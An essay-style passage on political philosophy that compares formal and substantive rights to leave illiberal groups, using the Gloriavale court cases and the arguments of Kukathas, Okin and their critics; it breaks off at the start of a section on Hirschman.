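# Formal and substantive rights of exit from illiberal groups

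## Illiberal groups and the right to leave them

A right of exit is a person's right to leave a group. Many liberal political philosophers argue that a state should not interfere with communities that govern their members by strict or unequal rules, as long as members are free to leave. They disagree about what being free to leave requires, and the disagreement matters most to people who grew up in these communities.

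Rose Standtrue, born in 1999, grew up in Gloriavale, a Christian community of about 600 people in an isolated part of New Zealand's South Island. Chief Judge Christina Inglis (2023), in *Pilgrim v Attorney General*, set out what the Employment Court heard about her life there. At about age six, Standtrue was helping in the kitchen and laundry. At 15 or 16 she left school and began working full time on the Teams, the rosters of women who cook, clean and wash for everyone. The Overseeing Shepherd, who has the final say on scripture and daily life, told her that God wanted her to make cheese. She signed the Declaration of Commitment, a lifelong promise to Christ and the community. She understood from the leaders that anyone who signed could never leave, and that breaking the promise meant hell. She left alone in September 2021.

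When a woman decides to leave an illiberal group, the state may owe her only a formal right of exit, which means ensuring that nobody stops her. Or it may owe her a substantive right of exit, which would also include shelter for the first weeks, schooling that prepared her to earn a living, and some knowledge of the outside world.

Gloriavale's leaders told the court that living there was a free choice. Virginia Courage, who left in 2019 with her husband and nine of her children, disagreed: "I wouldn't call it a choice. I would call it a risk assessment." Staying meant keeping her family, her friends and the promise of heaven. Inglis thought that experience had affected how both leavers and residents remembered life there, so the strongest evidence is probably what the Overseeing Shepherd, Howard Temple, conceded under questioning. He accepted that the community's education leaves children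 unequipped for the outside world, that it keeps them apart from that world to stop them leaving, and that not every young person would have the strength to go. A list supplied by the leaders showed that 17 boys and four girls had left between the ages of 15 and 17.

Inglis placed Standtrue and five other women near the end of the spectrum where a person has little or no real choice. She declared that the women had been employees. She did not rule on a right of exit, but the two issues overlap because a woman who refused to work would have had to leave.

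### Why liberals disagree about tolerating such groups

Gloriavale is an *illiberal group*, a community or association whose rules restrict its members in ways a liberal state could not restrict its citizens. Its leaders forbid members to join a trade union, reserve leadership for men, and expect members not to treat their earnings as their own. A government that imposed those rules on a whole population would no longer be liberal. The definition also covers milder cases, such as a church that refuses to ordain women, even if the church is not cruel and breaks no law.

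New Zealand's authorities have recently moved against Gloriavale on narrower grounds. In August the Employment Court ruled that labour inspectors had misread their own powers when they declined to act on the community (Employment Court of New Zealand, *2026 Decisions of public interest*, 2026). In September the charities board revoked the tax-exempt status of Gloriavale's trust for three years. According to Graham-McLay's *New Zealand commune's funding trust loses charity status over child labor* (2026), investigators had found that the trust's money enabled child labour and a failure to report sexual crime. In November the High Court upheld a decision to cancel the school's registration over student safety (1News, *Gloriavale school to close as High Court dismisses challenge*, 2026).

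Most liberals want the state to stop child labour and sexual crime wherever they occur. It is harder to decide what the state should do about a group in which those crimes have stopped but adult women still obey male leaders, work without wages, keep quiet in meetings, and tell a court that they are content.

*Toleration liberals* put tolerance of differing ways of life first and limit state interference in groups. They argue that people disagree deeply about how to live, so a state that enforces its own answer will force some citizens to act against conscience. Groups also let people act together without the state and, if necessary, against it. Chandran Kukathas takes this position furthest. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago*, Norton (2003) summarizes his view that minority groups should get no special rights, but can run themselves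 illiberally, and that members who dislike this can leave. Without that freedom to leave, a toleration liberal has trouble explaining how a community differs from a prison for members who disagree.

The clause depends on an older idea, that membership of a religious group is voluntary. The English philosopher John Locke gave this idea its classic form in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* in 1689. He argued that religion consists in inward persuasion and that force cannot persuade. Faith therefore cannot pass from parent to child as land does. "Nobody is born a member of any church", he wrote; a church is a society that people join of their own accord. It may therefore exhort, admonish and advise its members, and if that fails, it may at most expel the offender. Force and property belong to the civil government, so excommunication cannot take away any civil goods that a person formerly possessed.

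Locke knew that children grow up in their parents' churches, but he claimed that birth alone gives a church no authority over anyone. Pearl Valor, another of the six women, made much the same point. She replied, "I was born there. I didn't join," when a lawyer suggested that members must live by the community's rules.

Gloriavale does not fit Locke's assumption that a person cast out of a church would still have a house and a trade. Graham-McLay reported that members live on land the trust owns and work in its businesses. Someone raised there has no civil goods to take, so the leaders can follow the letter of Locke's rule even though anyone who leaves loses home and work on the same day. One former member, in evidence reported in the Otago Daily Times' *Court rules Gloriavale members were 'employees' from age six*, recalled leaders warning that people who left would "lose pretty much everything".

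*Autonomy liberals* start instead from the value of each person's ability to examine and revise the life they lead. On their view, a community that raises children who cannot seriously consider another life has damaged that ability, which liberal institutions exist to protect, even if it never stops anyone from leaving. The philosopher Joel Feinberg spoke of a child's right to an open future, and autonomy liberals usually look to schools to secure it.

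Toleration liberals worry about who would use that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* gives the example of Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has barred people under 18 from mosques and kept Uighur children from using their own language in class. The government has defended these measures partly as a way of keeping the children's futures open. That a bad government can use the argument as cover ought to trouble autonomy liberals. It doesn't follow that teaching a Gloriavale girl a trade is the same kind of act, but autonomy liberals have to say what the difference is.

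### The formal and the substantive right

Both camps accept a right of exit. They split over its content, and the split needs two exact definitions.

Members have a *formal right of exit* if nobody may use force or law to stop them from leaving the group, however hard leaving would be. Kukathas defends this version. To show how little it demands, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a wife who is extremely poor, terrified of the outside world, and tormented by her husband. Under this definition, she is free to leave him as long as he does not physically restrain her.

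A member of a group has a *substantive right of exit* if she has the right to leave and the knowledge, abilities, resources and alternatives she needs to use it. Susan Moller Okin, the political philosopher most closely associated with this idea, calls such a right "realistic". William Galston broke the idea into four conditions. The member must know that other ways of life exist and be able to assess them. She must also have enough psychological independence, meaning freedom from brainwashing, to act on her assessment, and be able to enter another way of life and take part in it.

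By Temple's own testimony, Standtrue's upbringing did not meet the last condition and may not have met the others. He agreed that young people born at Gloriavale choose without experience of life outside, and explained that the community discourages critical thinking in anyone who has become a true Christian. So on the evening before she left, Standtrue could have had the full formal right to leave while lacking much of the substantive right.

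People who start from toleration can still disagree about whether a right of exit should be formal or substantive. Galston sees public value in a diversity of ways of life, including those of groups that turn dissenters away, but he still requires all four conditions. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but think his means are inadequate, because a right not to be coerced when leaving must be supported by real capabilities to leave.

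The formal version has a practical advantage because an outsider can usually check whether someone blocked a member's way out. Galston's conditions come in degrees, and the third is especially hard to judge. When counsel asked Dr Norris, the court's own expert in the Gloriavale case, how to tell a woman's deliberate choice to stay from the effect of undue influence, she called it "the million dollar question". Norris added that if a woman says she is happy in her role, it is hard for anyone else to declare her wrong.

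### What a right to leave consists of

The word "right" covers several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished early in the twentieth century. His scheme shows what a group member has, and what she still lacks, when someone tells her she has a right to leave.

A *permission* to leave is the absence of a duty to stay. If Standtrue had this permission, she wronged nobody by leaving. But a permission alone puts no one else under a duty, so the leaders could have padlocked the gate without breaching any duty to her. A *claim* not to be stopped would have given other people a duty to let her leave. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, draws the same distinction for people leaving a country and argues that they have a claim, not just a permission, because their state has a duty not to interfere.

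The permission and the claim cover a member's physical departure, but not her status as a member. To end her obligations to the group, she needs a *power*, which is the ability to change one's own or someone else's rights and duties by an act such as marrying or resigning. She also needs an *immunity* from being kept in, which means that nobody in the group can refuse her resignation or go on treating her as bound.

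A person can have a formal right to leave a group without a substantive one, as Marian Guinn discovered in Oklahoma. Guinn had joined the Church of Christ in Collinsville as an adult. In 1980 its elders confronted her about a relationship with a man outside the church, and in September 1981 they warned that they would begin proceedings to withdraw the congregation's fellowship from her unless she repented. In a letter later quoted by Christianity Today, she replied, "I withdraw my membership immediately!" The elders still read the congregation the scriptures she had broken and sent the same information to four neighbouring churches. One elder told her that withdrawing her membership was doctrinally impossible, because a person born into a family can never truly leave it.

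Nobody stopped Guinn from leaving, but the elders denied that leaving changed anything, which amounts to denying her the power and the immunity. In *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville*, Vice Chief Justice Opala (1989) held for the Supreme Court of Oklahoma that her membership ended when she told the elders she was leaving. Her consent protected them from liability for what they did before then. They were subject to liability like anyone else for their later actions, and the court sent that part of the case back for a new trial.

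The immunity does not cover shunning. Opala distinguished shunning from active discipline and, following a federal ruling about the Jehovah's Witnesses, held that a church may shun a former member without her consent. An ex-member who can stop the elders from governing her therefore still cannot make her old friends talk to her.

Opala also allowed that a person might waive the right to withdraw, provided the waiver was knowing and intelligent. Guinn had not waived it, since she testified that nobody had taught her that membership was permanent. Standtrue's case would have been more difficult, because she signed a lifelong commitment and understood it to be one. An Oklahoma ruling has no force in New Zealand, but the reasoning raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes to rely on the formal right alone. To decide whether such a signature was knowing and intelligent, a court would have to ask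 what the signer knew and what alternatives she had, which are the questions the substantive right was supposed to add.

The formal right, fully stated, includes all four of Hohfeld's elements. The words "or law" add the power and the immunity, since a judge who ordered Standtrue back to her roster because she had signed would be using law to prevent her departure. A member who leaves can end her obligations to the group, but she keeps some others, such as a parent's obligations to her children.

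A claim to help with leaving is separate from the other four rights. Standtrue could have had the permission, the claim, the power and the immunity and still had no money for a bus. Those four either require other people not to interfere or make their attempts to bind her ineffective. A claim to help requires somebody to act, by paying, housing or teaching her, so it needs its own justification and an account of who bears the cost. The distinction is slightly less clear for police help, since a claim against interference may include a claim to protection from it. On that reading, the formal right includes an escort to the gate but not a room in town.

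### Expulsion, emigration and secession

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a member has left a group or been expelled. Zion Pilgrim, a senior man at Gloriavale, had begun to question the leaders' reading of the Bible. They summoned him to a meeting, berated him for more than two hours, and offered him a choice between coming back as a nobody and leaving. He and his family left. A right of exit gave him nothing he wanted, because the leaders were already pushing him out. The threat of expulsion also disciplines those who stay. Inglis found that the women worked without complaint partly because they feared falling "out of unity" with the leaders and eventually having to leave.

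Emigration is departure from a territory, and Sharp points out that emigrants need not break their social ties and usually keep their citizenship. Guinn left a church but stayed in the town, where its congregation made up about five per cent of the population. For someone at Gloriavale, leaving the group also means leaving the place, because the community owns the land its members live on. A person who leaves a group inside a liberal state still has an advantage over an emigrant, because she is already a citizen of the society she is entering and it cannot refuse her at the border. The value of this advantage varies. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, notes that the nature of a right of exit depends partly on the surrounding society and on the position of the person leaving.

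Secession involves property. If thirty Gloriavale families wanted to leave together and take a third of the dairy farms, they would need a claim to divide what the community holds in common, and neither the formal nor the substantive right of exit includes one. A substantive right might entitle each of them to enough to start again, but that amount would depend on their needs, not on how much the community owns or how much of it their work produced. Standtrue's claim as a worker is different again because it is based on employment law. Once the court had declared her an employee, she could seek the legal minimum pay for her years on the Teams, and she could have done so even if she had never left.

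## Kukathas's case for a formal right of exit

Political philosophers who write about communities like Gloriavale usually ask what the state should do about them. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks who should have authority in the first place. Fagan notes in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that this sets him apart from most of his colleagues. If the state's task is to promote the right values, somebody has to choose those values for everyone, and people who disagree will live under rules they think are wrong. Kukathas would prefer many authorities, each with as much power as its members go along with, and none able to stop a member from leaving.

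Kukathas first made this case in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and gave the full version in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). His argument has the following premises.

1. People disagree deeply about how to live, and no authority has perfect access to the truth about who is right.
2. Nobody should force a person to act against conscience, even if that person's conscience is mistaken.
3. People who disagree should therefore tolerate one another, which means putting up with ways of life they may despise.
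4. Because people follow their consciences in company with others, they must be free to associate with anyone who will have them, including on illiberal terms.
5. Anyone who is free to associate is also free to dissociate, so no association has a right to make a member stay.
6. The right to leave is the only fundamental right a member has against her group. Her other rights either derive from it or come from the group itself.

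Kukathas concludes that a state should leave illiberal groups to run themselves and should refuse to help them hold anyone.

Kukathas calls the right to leave inalienable, says that it holds whether or not the community recognizes it, and describes it as "the individual's only fundamental right" (quoted in Fagan 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*). He says a community has a "no-right" to coerce anyone into staying. In Hohfeld's scheme a no-right is the lack of a claim, so Gloriavale's leaders had no claim that Standtrue remain.

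Nobody can waive an inalienable right, so Standtrue's lifelong commitment could not have bound her, even if she fully understood it. Kukathas can therefore defend her right to leave without the inquiry into her state of mind that the Oklahoma ruling would require.

Kukathas offers a woman at Gloriavale much less while she stays. In his view, she has no fundamental right to speak in meetings or to choose her own work, and has those rights only if the leaders grant them.

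### Why conscience comes before autonomy

Kukathas starts from conscience because he thinks it is the most important source of human motivation, though he does not claim that it always defeats fear or appetite. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), a largely admiring review of the book, he ranks it first because it is "what we think should guide us", whether or not we follow it. Norton adds that Kukathas points to the anguish people feel when they act against conscience, and to those who have preferred death to doing so.

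Kukathas gives autonomy no such standing, because many people neither practise it nor want it. His example is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district and may be poorly equipped to evaluate his beliefs. He is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill, and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his worldview. A state that tried to make him autonomous would impose a value he could reasonably do without.

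Cases are harder when people inside one group disagree. Suppose some members of a church revise their beliefs and cannot in good conscience go back to the old ones. In *O arquipélago liberal*, an article in Portuguese that sketches the theory of the later book, Kukathas (1998) says that the church cannot justify forcing them to recant, and that the best outcome would be for it to tolerate them. But the majority may be convinced that it cannot keep open dissenters in its fellowship, and a state that ordered it to do so would override the majority's conscience. Kukathas's solution is for the two sides to part, so that neither has to give in.

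On this view, Gloriavale's leaders did not violate Zion Pilgrim's fundamental right when they told him to come back as a nobody or leave. Kukathas admits that toleration alone does not determine which side must go or who keeps the property, and he leaves those questions to the facts of each case. They may be the most important questions for a family with no house or savings of its own.

The reviewer for Mises Review doubts that Kukathas can rest so much of his case on conscience. Thomas Aquinas held that a person who acts on a mistaken conscience still does wrong, unless the ignorance was unavoidable. If Aquinas was right, it is not obvious that others must always respect such a person's acts of conscience, particularly those done to somebody else.

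Baccarini and Perhat find a related problem within Kukathas's theory. If the consciences of a group's leaders count for so much, they ask, why may the leaders not stop members from leaving when conscience requires it? Kukathas's answer is that nobody is entitled to commandeer another person's conscience. Forcing a member to stay does that to her, while her departure leaves the leaders free to believe and worship as before. But a group can also commandeer someone's conscience by bringing her up so that she could never manage outside it. Baccarini and Perhat think that anyone who objects to forcing members to stay for this reason should also object to such an upbringing.

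Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens and still get home. Kukathas takes this to show that conscience can require a person to give up some of his freedom to choose. Baccarini and Perhat ask about the crew, whose ears Odysseus blocked. Perhaps some of the sailors would have thought the song worth dying for, but he decided for them. A child whose parents limit her schooling to keep her in the community is in the crew's position, and the example is much less appealing from their point of view.

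### The archipelago

Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago where most of the islanders live by chance. Each island has its own authority, and the sea around it is unaffected by what happens on shore. Some people are content on the harshest islands, others long to leave a paradise, and anyone may leave by sea. Sailors have developed conventions, and a few powers deal with pirates, but nobody commands the whole archipelago. Occasionally someone becomes so convinced that it needs a commander that he tries to turn it into dry land.

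Kukathas wants his picture of society to replace older ones, such as the body politic and Plato's ship of state, which make a single order seem necessary for a society to exist. His model is the society of states. No authority stands above France and Indonesia, yet they trade, sign treaties and mostly leave each other alone. Most states also refuse to recognize any right of another state to stop its nationals from leaving.

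On this account, a society is liberal to the extent that it tolerates dissent. An Amish settlement is illiberal because it does not tolerate dissent, but a country that leaves the Amish alone is more liberal for doing so. A liberal empire can contain illiberal societies, and a liberal community can contain highly illiberal families. In principle, even a society made up only of intolerant associations could be minimally liberal, provided dissenters did not have to stay in them.

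This arrangement depends on a form of toleration that requires little more than indifference and is compatible with contempt. The legal scholar Adeno Addis calls such toleration a false charity, because it leaves minorities on the margins and engages in no dialogue with them. Kukathas replies that minorities want different things. The Amish and the Hutterites mostly want to be left alone, and some Aboriginal groups guard their sacred knowledge from curious anthropologists. Getting to know a group better also does not always improve relations, since people who talk more with neo-Nazis may end up liking them less.

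Kukathas (2001) rejects cultural rights altogether in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, a lecture that sides with multiculturalism against Susan Moller Okin. He argues that groups matter only because they matter to individuals, and that they must survive on their own resources. A language or church that cannot keep its members' loyalty will decline, and the state should not subsidize it. By this reasoning, Gloriavale had no special claim to the tax-exempt status that its trust has now lost.

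Kukathas says that a national society and the society of states differ only in degree. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, whose remark about international society suggested the comparison to him, objected that a political society has a common life, built up over generations, which its members want to pass on to their children. Kukathas answers that elites create this common life, often against the will of many people, and remake it when it suits them. For example, Australian schoolchildren used to mark Empire Day, but thirty years later almost no schoolchildren there had heard of it.

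But the comparison with states also creates a difficulty for Kukathas. Citizens of a liberal country are free to emigrate, yet liberals still insist that its government respect their freedom of speech, their property and their right to a fair trial. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, says that the relevant question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that a member needs no other rights. Someone who resigns from a chess club risks almost nothing. Standtrue faced losing her home, her work and the company of her family, which is much closer to what an emigrant gives up.

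### Acquiescence and the woman who never thinks of leaving

Kukathas bases a group's authority on its members' *acquiescence*, meaning that they go along with it without having chosen it. Unlike Locke, he does not require them to have joined the group.

Kukathas argues that a practice has "a certain minimal legitimacy" when the members of a community do not reject it. This acquiescence need not be enthusiastic, and it falls short of full voluntary consent. Outsiders should be wary of threatening such a practice, because it probably means something to the people who live by it. They may still criticize it and press for reform.

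Kukathas's clearest illustration is Fatima, whose case Baccarini and Perhat report from the 2003 book. She lives in a village where her main role is to be a wife and mother. She has accepted that role and has no wish to live anywhere else. Nobody forbids her to leave, though she may not know that leaving is possible. Kukathas says that both Fatima and her society are free. She could reject her life if she chose, but she "may not choose at all and still remain free".

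Kukathas bases this judgment on a view about freedom. "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free," he writes in a passage quoted by Fagan. Freedom depends on whether a person may act on the preferences he has. Fatima's preferences came from her mother, her teachers and her religion, but on this view that does not affect her freedom. Similarly, Kukathas holds that a member is no less free even if she would lose a great deal by leaving.

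Fatima is a convenient example because she is content. Baccarini and Perhat change that fact in their example of Meliha, who lives in a closed community where her husband and tradition decide everything except what to cook and when to clean. She finds her community's outlook morally outrageous, but she stays because others have misled her into thinking that there is nowhere else to live. Nobody has coerced her, yet the formal right of exit does not help her, and she goes on living in a way that her conscience condemns.

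Meliha's case raises a problem for acquiescence as well as for freedom. To an outsider, both women would look like wives who keep house and do not leave. If acquiescence means only that a member has not openly rejected her group, Meliha acquiesces, and her silence helps to legitimize something she detests. If it means that she does not reject the group in her own mind, somebody would have to find out what she thinks, which is very difficult in a community that punishes complaint.

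Baccarini and Perhat then question Fatima's contentment. They imagine a judge, Meghan, who sincerely convicts a defendant after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. Meghan follows her best judgment, but it seems more accurate to say that the agency's conscience prevailed. A person can therefore be free in Kukathas's sense, because nobody stops her from doing what she prefers, even though somebody else has determined what she will think is right. This is the most damaging of the objections because Kukathas values the freedom to leave as a protection for conscience.

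Kukathas replies to this kind of worry that outsiders who discount a woman's stated preferences because her upbringing produced them also deny her a voice, and that they cannot empower her by treating what she says as inauthentic. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to remove Fatima from her village for her own good, but a weaker one to Baccarini and Perhat, who would let her stay and ask only that she know about other lives and be capable of choosing one. It is weaker because a teacher can tell Fatima about the next town without treating her contentment as false.

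Kukathas also replies that some communities object in conscience to the teaching itself. He argues that respect for conscience has to include respect for people who reject freedom of conscience as a value. The parents' convictions then have to be weighed against convictions their daughter has not yet had the chance to form.

### Somewhere to go

A right to leave is of little use without a place to go. In 1992 Kukathas wrote that exit requires a wider society for departing members to enter. He takes this to require both other associations that will accept dissenters and legal and political institutions in the wider society that do not recognize a group's authority to refuse them permission to leave.

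These conditions are modest but go further than the bare right. The ban on recognizing a refusal requires the state only to withhold its help from the group. But a member has a destination only if other people are willing to provide one, and the formal right does not oblige anyone to do so.

Jeff Spinner-Halev, a political theorist, objects that the archipelago contains no wider society of the kind Kukathas requires. When Standtrue left Gloriavale, she entered New Zealand, which has a labour market open to strangers and courts that would hear her claim for wages. In a society made up only of islands, she would have needed another island to admit her. Freedom of association includes the freedom to turn people away, so every island could refuse her without wronging her.

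The model of international society makes this worry worse. Kukathas concedes in a footnote that severe limits on immigration compromise the norm of free exit in practice. A refugee may have the right to leave her country but find no other that will admit her. He relies partly on *non-refoulement*, the rule of international law that forbids states to send refugees back to places where they face persecution, but this rule protects people who have already reached another country.

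Kukathas could answer that real groups are rarely completely isolated. He treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, and notes that an Aboriginal community that wants to keep trading with the rest of Australia cannot expect much independence from Australian law. People who leave may also found their own authority, but that takes land and companions, and a woman who leaves alone has neither. And if the society outside the groups has open markets, common courts and jobs for anyone who arrives, it begins to look like an ordinary liberal state.

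The philosopher Michael Otsuka would keep the archipelago but require every community, even a theocracy, to educate its young people so that they could choose among societies and leave without endangering their well-being. Baccarini and Perhat expect the leaders of illiberal communities to refuse, because their communities would lose members, and they ask who would have the authority to make them comply. If a central body has that authority, they see little difference between Otsuka's archipelago and a tolerant liberal state.

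Kukathas asks less of groups, so his position requires less enforcement, but someone still has to intervene if leaders lock members in. According to Fagan, Kukathas wants political authority to uphold a framework of law within which individuals and groups can live peacefully, and to be indifferent to everything else. He does not want the state to disappear. Kukathas says that people who live through a state's collapse never welcome it, and he favours federations because they divide power.

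### What a group may do to those who stay

Kukathas's account of the limits on groups has changed. In 1992 he held that communities could not enslave or physically coerce their members, and that liberal prohibitions on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" would bind them. Green remarks that this last limit "seems unmotivated" given the rest of the argument. If a member's only fundamental right is to leave, a group that treats her cruelly but lets her go has respected that right. A ban on cruelty needs another premise, perhaps that some treatment is wrong whatever the group believes, and such a premise is hard to defend within a theory that leaves moral disputes to the groups themselves.

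Baccarini and Perhat quote a 2002 essay in which Kukathas accepts that a liberal order of his kind may contain female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and "the physical oppression of women". He says this is bad enough, even if his position does not entitle parents to kill their children, and that it leaves many vulnerable people, particularly children, at the mercy of their groups. In his 2003 book, he still holds that the state should not have the power to reform groups, even though some will oppress their members.

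This is consistent, and Kukathas deserves credit for stating the consequence openly. But it is hard to reconcile with what he told an audience about a year earlier, that nobody can claim an exemption from the law on cultural grounds and that culture does not justify acts that are criminal, tortious or in breach of contract. Genital mutilation is a crime in many countries. The state can prosecute the parents if the wider society's criminal law applies inside the group, but not if each island makes its own criminal law.

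It matters a great deal whether Kukathas means that groups must obey the state's criminal law or that they may write their own. Gloriavale would be far less frightening if it had to obey New Zealand's criminal law, and many people who reject the archipelago could accept that arrangement. The passages from 2001 describe groups inside an existing state with a common legal system, while the archipelago describes a free society in which authority is much more dispersed. That may explain the difference, but a prosecutor would still not know whether to apply the criminal law to such a group.

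Children are the hardest case for the theory because a small child cannot leave. Norton, who sympathizes with Kukathas more than most reviewers do, disagrees with him about children. Norton thinks the state "ought to be able to exit the child" if parents refuse medical care or fall below a minimal standard. He also wants the state to ensure that everybody receives an education and that people who leave have another way to support themselves.

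### The danger of a power to correct groups

Kukathas agrees with his critics about much of what goes on inside groups. He says that elites will usually dominate everyone else, that many families will bully their daughters into bad marriages, and that many members go along only because others have socialized or manipulated them into it. But he disagrees about the remedy. A society would have to create a greater power to correct these imbalances, and he sees little reason to expect that power to reduce them.

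People who can capture a village council are better placed than their weaker neighbours to capture a ministry. If a different elite controls the central government, it will often have more in common with the village elite than with the villagers. The state also has its own interests, above all in preserving its legitimacy and its rule. Kukathas also draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's point that people come to recognize themselves in the categories officials use to regulate them. A state with the power to define women's interests may produce women who fit a definition that does not necessarily serve them.

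Kukathas writes in the 2003 book that "might always comes clothed in the philosophy of right." What even a liberal state refuses to tolerate, he argues, will mostly reflect the balance of power within it, whatever principles its officials cite.

Kukathas's main historical case is Australia, where for much of the twentieth century governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and had them raised in white foster homes. As Kukathas tells it, most of the officials meant well. They thought they were sparing the children stigma and giving them an education they would otherwise have missed. Some also thought that the race was dying out and that this might not be a bad thing. The report on these children, known as the Stolen Generations, later documented the trauma to them and their parents. The removals began to end only in the 1970s.

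Kukathas also argues more generally that the longing for social unity led to the most horrifying outcomes in the twentieth century. He names the Soviet Union and modern China as states that left subordinate authorities very little independence. An Amish father named Yoder could challenge the state of Wisconsin over his children's schooling and win in the United States Supreme Court, but Kukathas observes that nobody could imagine him challenging Moscow.

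The Australian case is strong evidence against one kind of intervention. Officials who believed they were doing good broke up families in the name of opportunity, and a theorist who wants the state to liberalize minorities should explain why this would not happen again. But the removals also violated freedom of association almost completely, because the children had not asked to leave and could not go home. Sheltering a woman who asks the police for help is very different.

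Kukathas accepts a state strong enough to overrule a family when a member asks it to. He says that British courts rightly annul forced marriages when a bride appeals to them, because she married under duress and her community cannot expect the wider society to enforce its norms against her. He opposes a state that decides for itself which families need reform. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help a daughter who is too frightened to appeal or doesn't know that she can.

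Norton thinks the record of failed interventions shows only that states should be cautious, not that they should never act. Kukathas's own account of acquiescence supports the same conclusion, since minimal legitimacy is only a reason to be careful with a practice. To justify a general refusal to intervene, he must also show that a state with the power to correct groups will usually do more harm than the groups would. One terrible policy and the crimes of totalitarian governments are reasons to take that claim seriously, but they do not establish it for a state with independent courts and a free press. The comparison would also have to count the people whom states have left in oppressive groups.

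Critics say that the archipelago merely decentralizes tyranny. Norton reports that Kukathas raises this objection himself, using the phrase "mosaic of tyrannies", and defends his theory against it. The best case for the mosaic is that a tyranny is less dangerous when it has neighbours, because people can escape from one small island to the next, and leaders who know this may treat their subjects better. When a single authority rules everywhere, people have nowhere to go. Kukathas grants that some lamentable traditions will flourish under his regime, but he thinks this is a smaller risk than letting one tradition rule unchecked.

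That comparison favours people who can move. For Meliha, or for a girl of ten at Gloriavale, the local authority is the only one she has ever known, and the existence of others elsewhere is no comfort to her. Baccarini and Perhat add that dispersing power is not the only way to restrain it. Constitutional states can degenerate too, and they mention Hungary and Poland as examples. But a government that abuses its citizens in such a state violates its own constitution, which its opponents can use against it. The archipelago's rules do not forbid elders to keep girls ignorant so that they will stay.

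## Okin's case for a realistic right of exit

On Kukathas's account, a girl whose elders have kept her ignorant has the same right to leave as her brother. Susan Moller Okin thought this equality was worth very little. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that women in many groups are much less able than men to use a right of exit, and that liberals who rely on that right cannot ignore the difference.

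Okin had been developing this argument for several years. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) pointed out that most cultures care a great deal about sex, marriage, child-rearing and inheritance, so a right to preserve a culture affects women more than men. Much of the control over women takes place at home, where courts seldom see it, and liberal defenders of minority groups had paid little attention to it. She reached a wider audience with the essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?", which first appeared in 1997 and became a book in 1999. According to a summary by Philosophie InDebate, she stressed there that powerful men can usually "determine and articulate the group's beliefs, practices, and interests".

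Toleration liberals could easily reply to these essays that a woman who disliked her culture could leave it. Okin had mentioned exit only in passing in 1998, but she made it her subject in 2002.

### The premises

Okin's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A liberal who defends a group's right to run itself does so for the sake of the individuals in it.
2. A right with that basis cannot justify keeping someone in the group against her will, so her right to leave overrides any right of the group.
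3. A right to leave protects a member only if she is able to use it.
4. Many groups give girls less of the schooling, independence and other means of leaving than they give boys.
5. The same groups tend to restrict women more heavily, so women have more reason to leave.

The members who most need the right of exit are therefore the least able to use it. Okin concludes that a formal right is not enough, and that a liberal defence of group rights fails unless women can realistically leave.

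Most of Okin's opponents accept the first two premises. She quotes Kukathas, who wrote in 1992, "What counts, ultimately, is how the lives of actual individuals are affected." The Israeli philosophers Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal, who defend public subsidies for Ultra-Orthodox Jews, concede that members have a right to leave. Will Kymlicka, the best-known defender of minority rights, says that people should have "the freedom and capacity to question and possibly revise" their community's traditions. By including "capacity," he comes close to accepting Okin's third premise, which Kukathas rejects.

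### How girls come to be less able to leave

Okin's 1998 evidence about schooling came largely from Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant pupils at a high school in urban California. The boys tended to feel that they could choose between their parents' culture and the American one, while the girls had to balance the two. Okin describes families who expect daughters, but not sons, to do housework even when it interferes with school, and who quite often take daughters out of school to marry. Many of the girls feared abuse in marriage, and an education would have enabled them to earn money and put them in a stronger position to resist it.

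Israel's Ultra-Orthodox Jews, one of Okin's own examples, complicate her fourth premise. Boys study religion and learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic, while girls get a broader education because they will have to support husbands who study. If schooling were all that mattered, a young woman there might be better prepared to leave than a young man. Okin objected to the boys' education as well, since it prepares them for hardly any other life. The premise is therefore a generalization with exceptions, and it has to be checked separately for each group and each kind of ability.

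A girl who is married early can lose any realistic chance of leaving her group before she is old enough to take it. In December 1996 an Iraqi immigrant in the American Midwest asked the police to find his missing daughter. He said he had arranged for her and her sister, aged 13 and 14, to marry two of his friends, who were in their late twenties, and that she had since run away with a boyfriend. The police arrested the father, both husbands and the boyfriend. Okin tells the story because probably nobody outside the family would have known about the marriages if the father had not reported them himself. One case cannot show how common such marriages are, but it suggests that official figures will miss many of them.

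Upbringing is harder to measure. *Multiculturalism and Feminism* retells Okin's story of a 17-year-old Indian student who faced a forced marriage that would stop her finishing high school. She said her parents' decision had "messed up" her plans and left her tormented. When a teacher suggested that she might resist, she bristled and replied, "In our religion, we have to think of our parents first." She felt bound to put them first even though she knew about another life and wanted it.

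The same upbringing can also give a woman more reason to leave. Okin quotes Margalit's description of Ultra-Orthodox girls who learn from an early age that they are dangerous sexual objects and that they may not sing in front of anyone outside their immediate family. Okin doubts that girls who learn this will grow up with much sense of what they are entitled to.

The Gloriavale leavers fit Okin's pattern, since the teenagers on the leaders' list were mostly boys. But the numbers are small, and the gap could have other causes. The leaders may have pushed out more boys, or more of the girls may have been content.

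### Why unequal exit means unequal influence

The second step of Okin's argument concerns women who never leave. It draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that the terms on which people can leave a situation affect their power within it.

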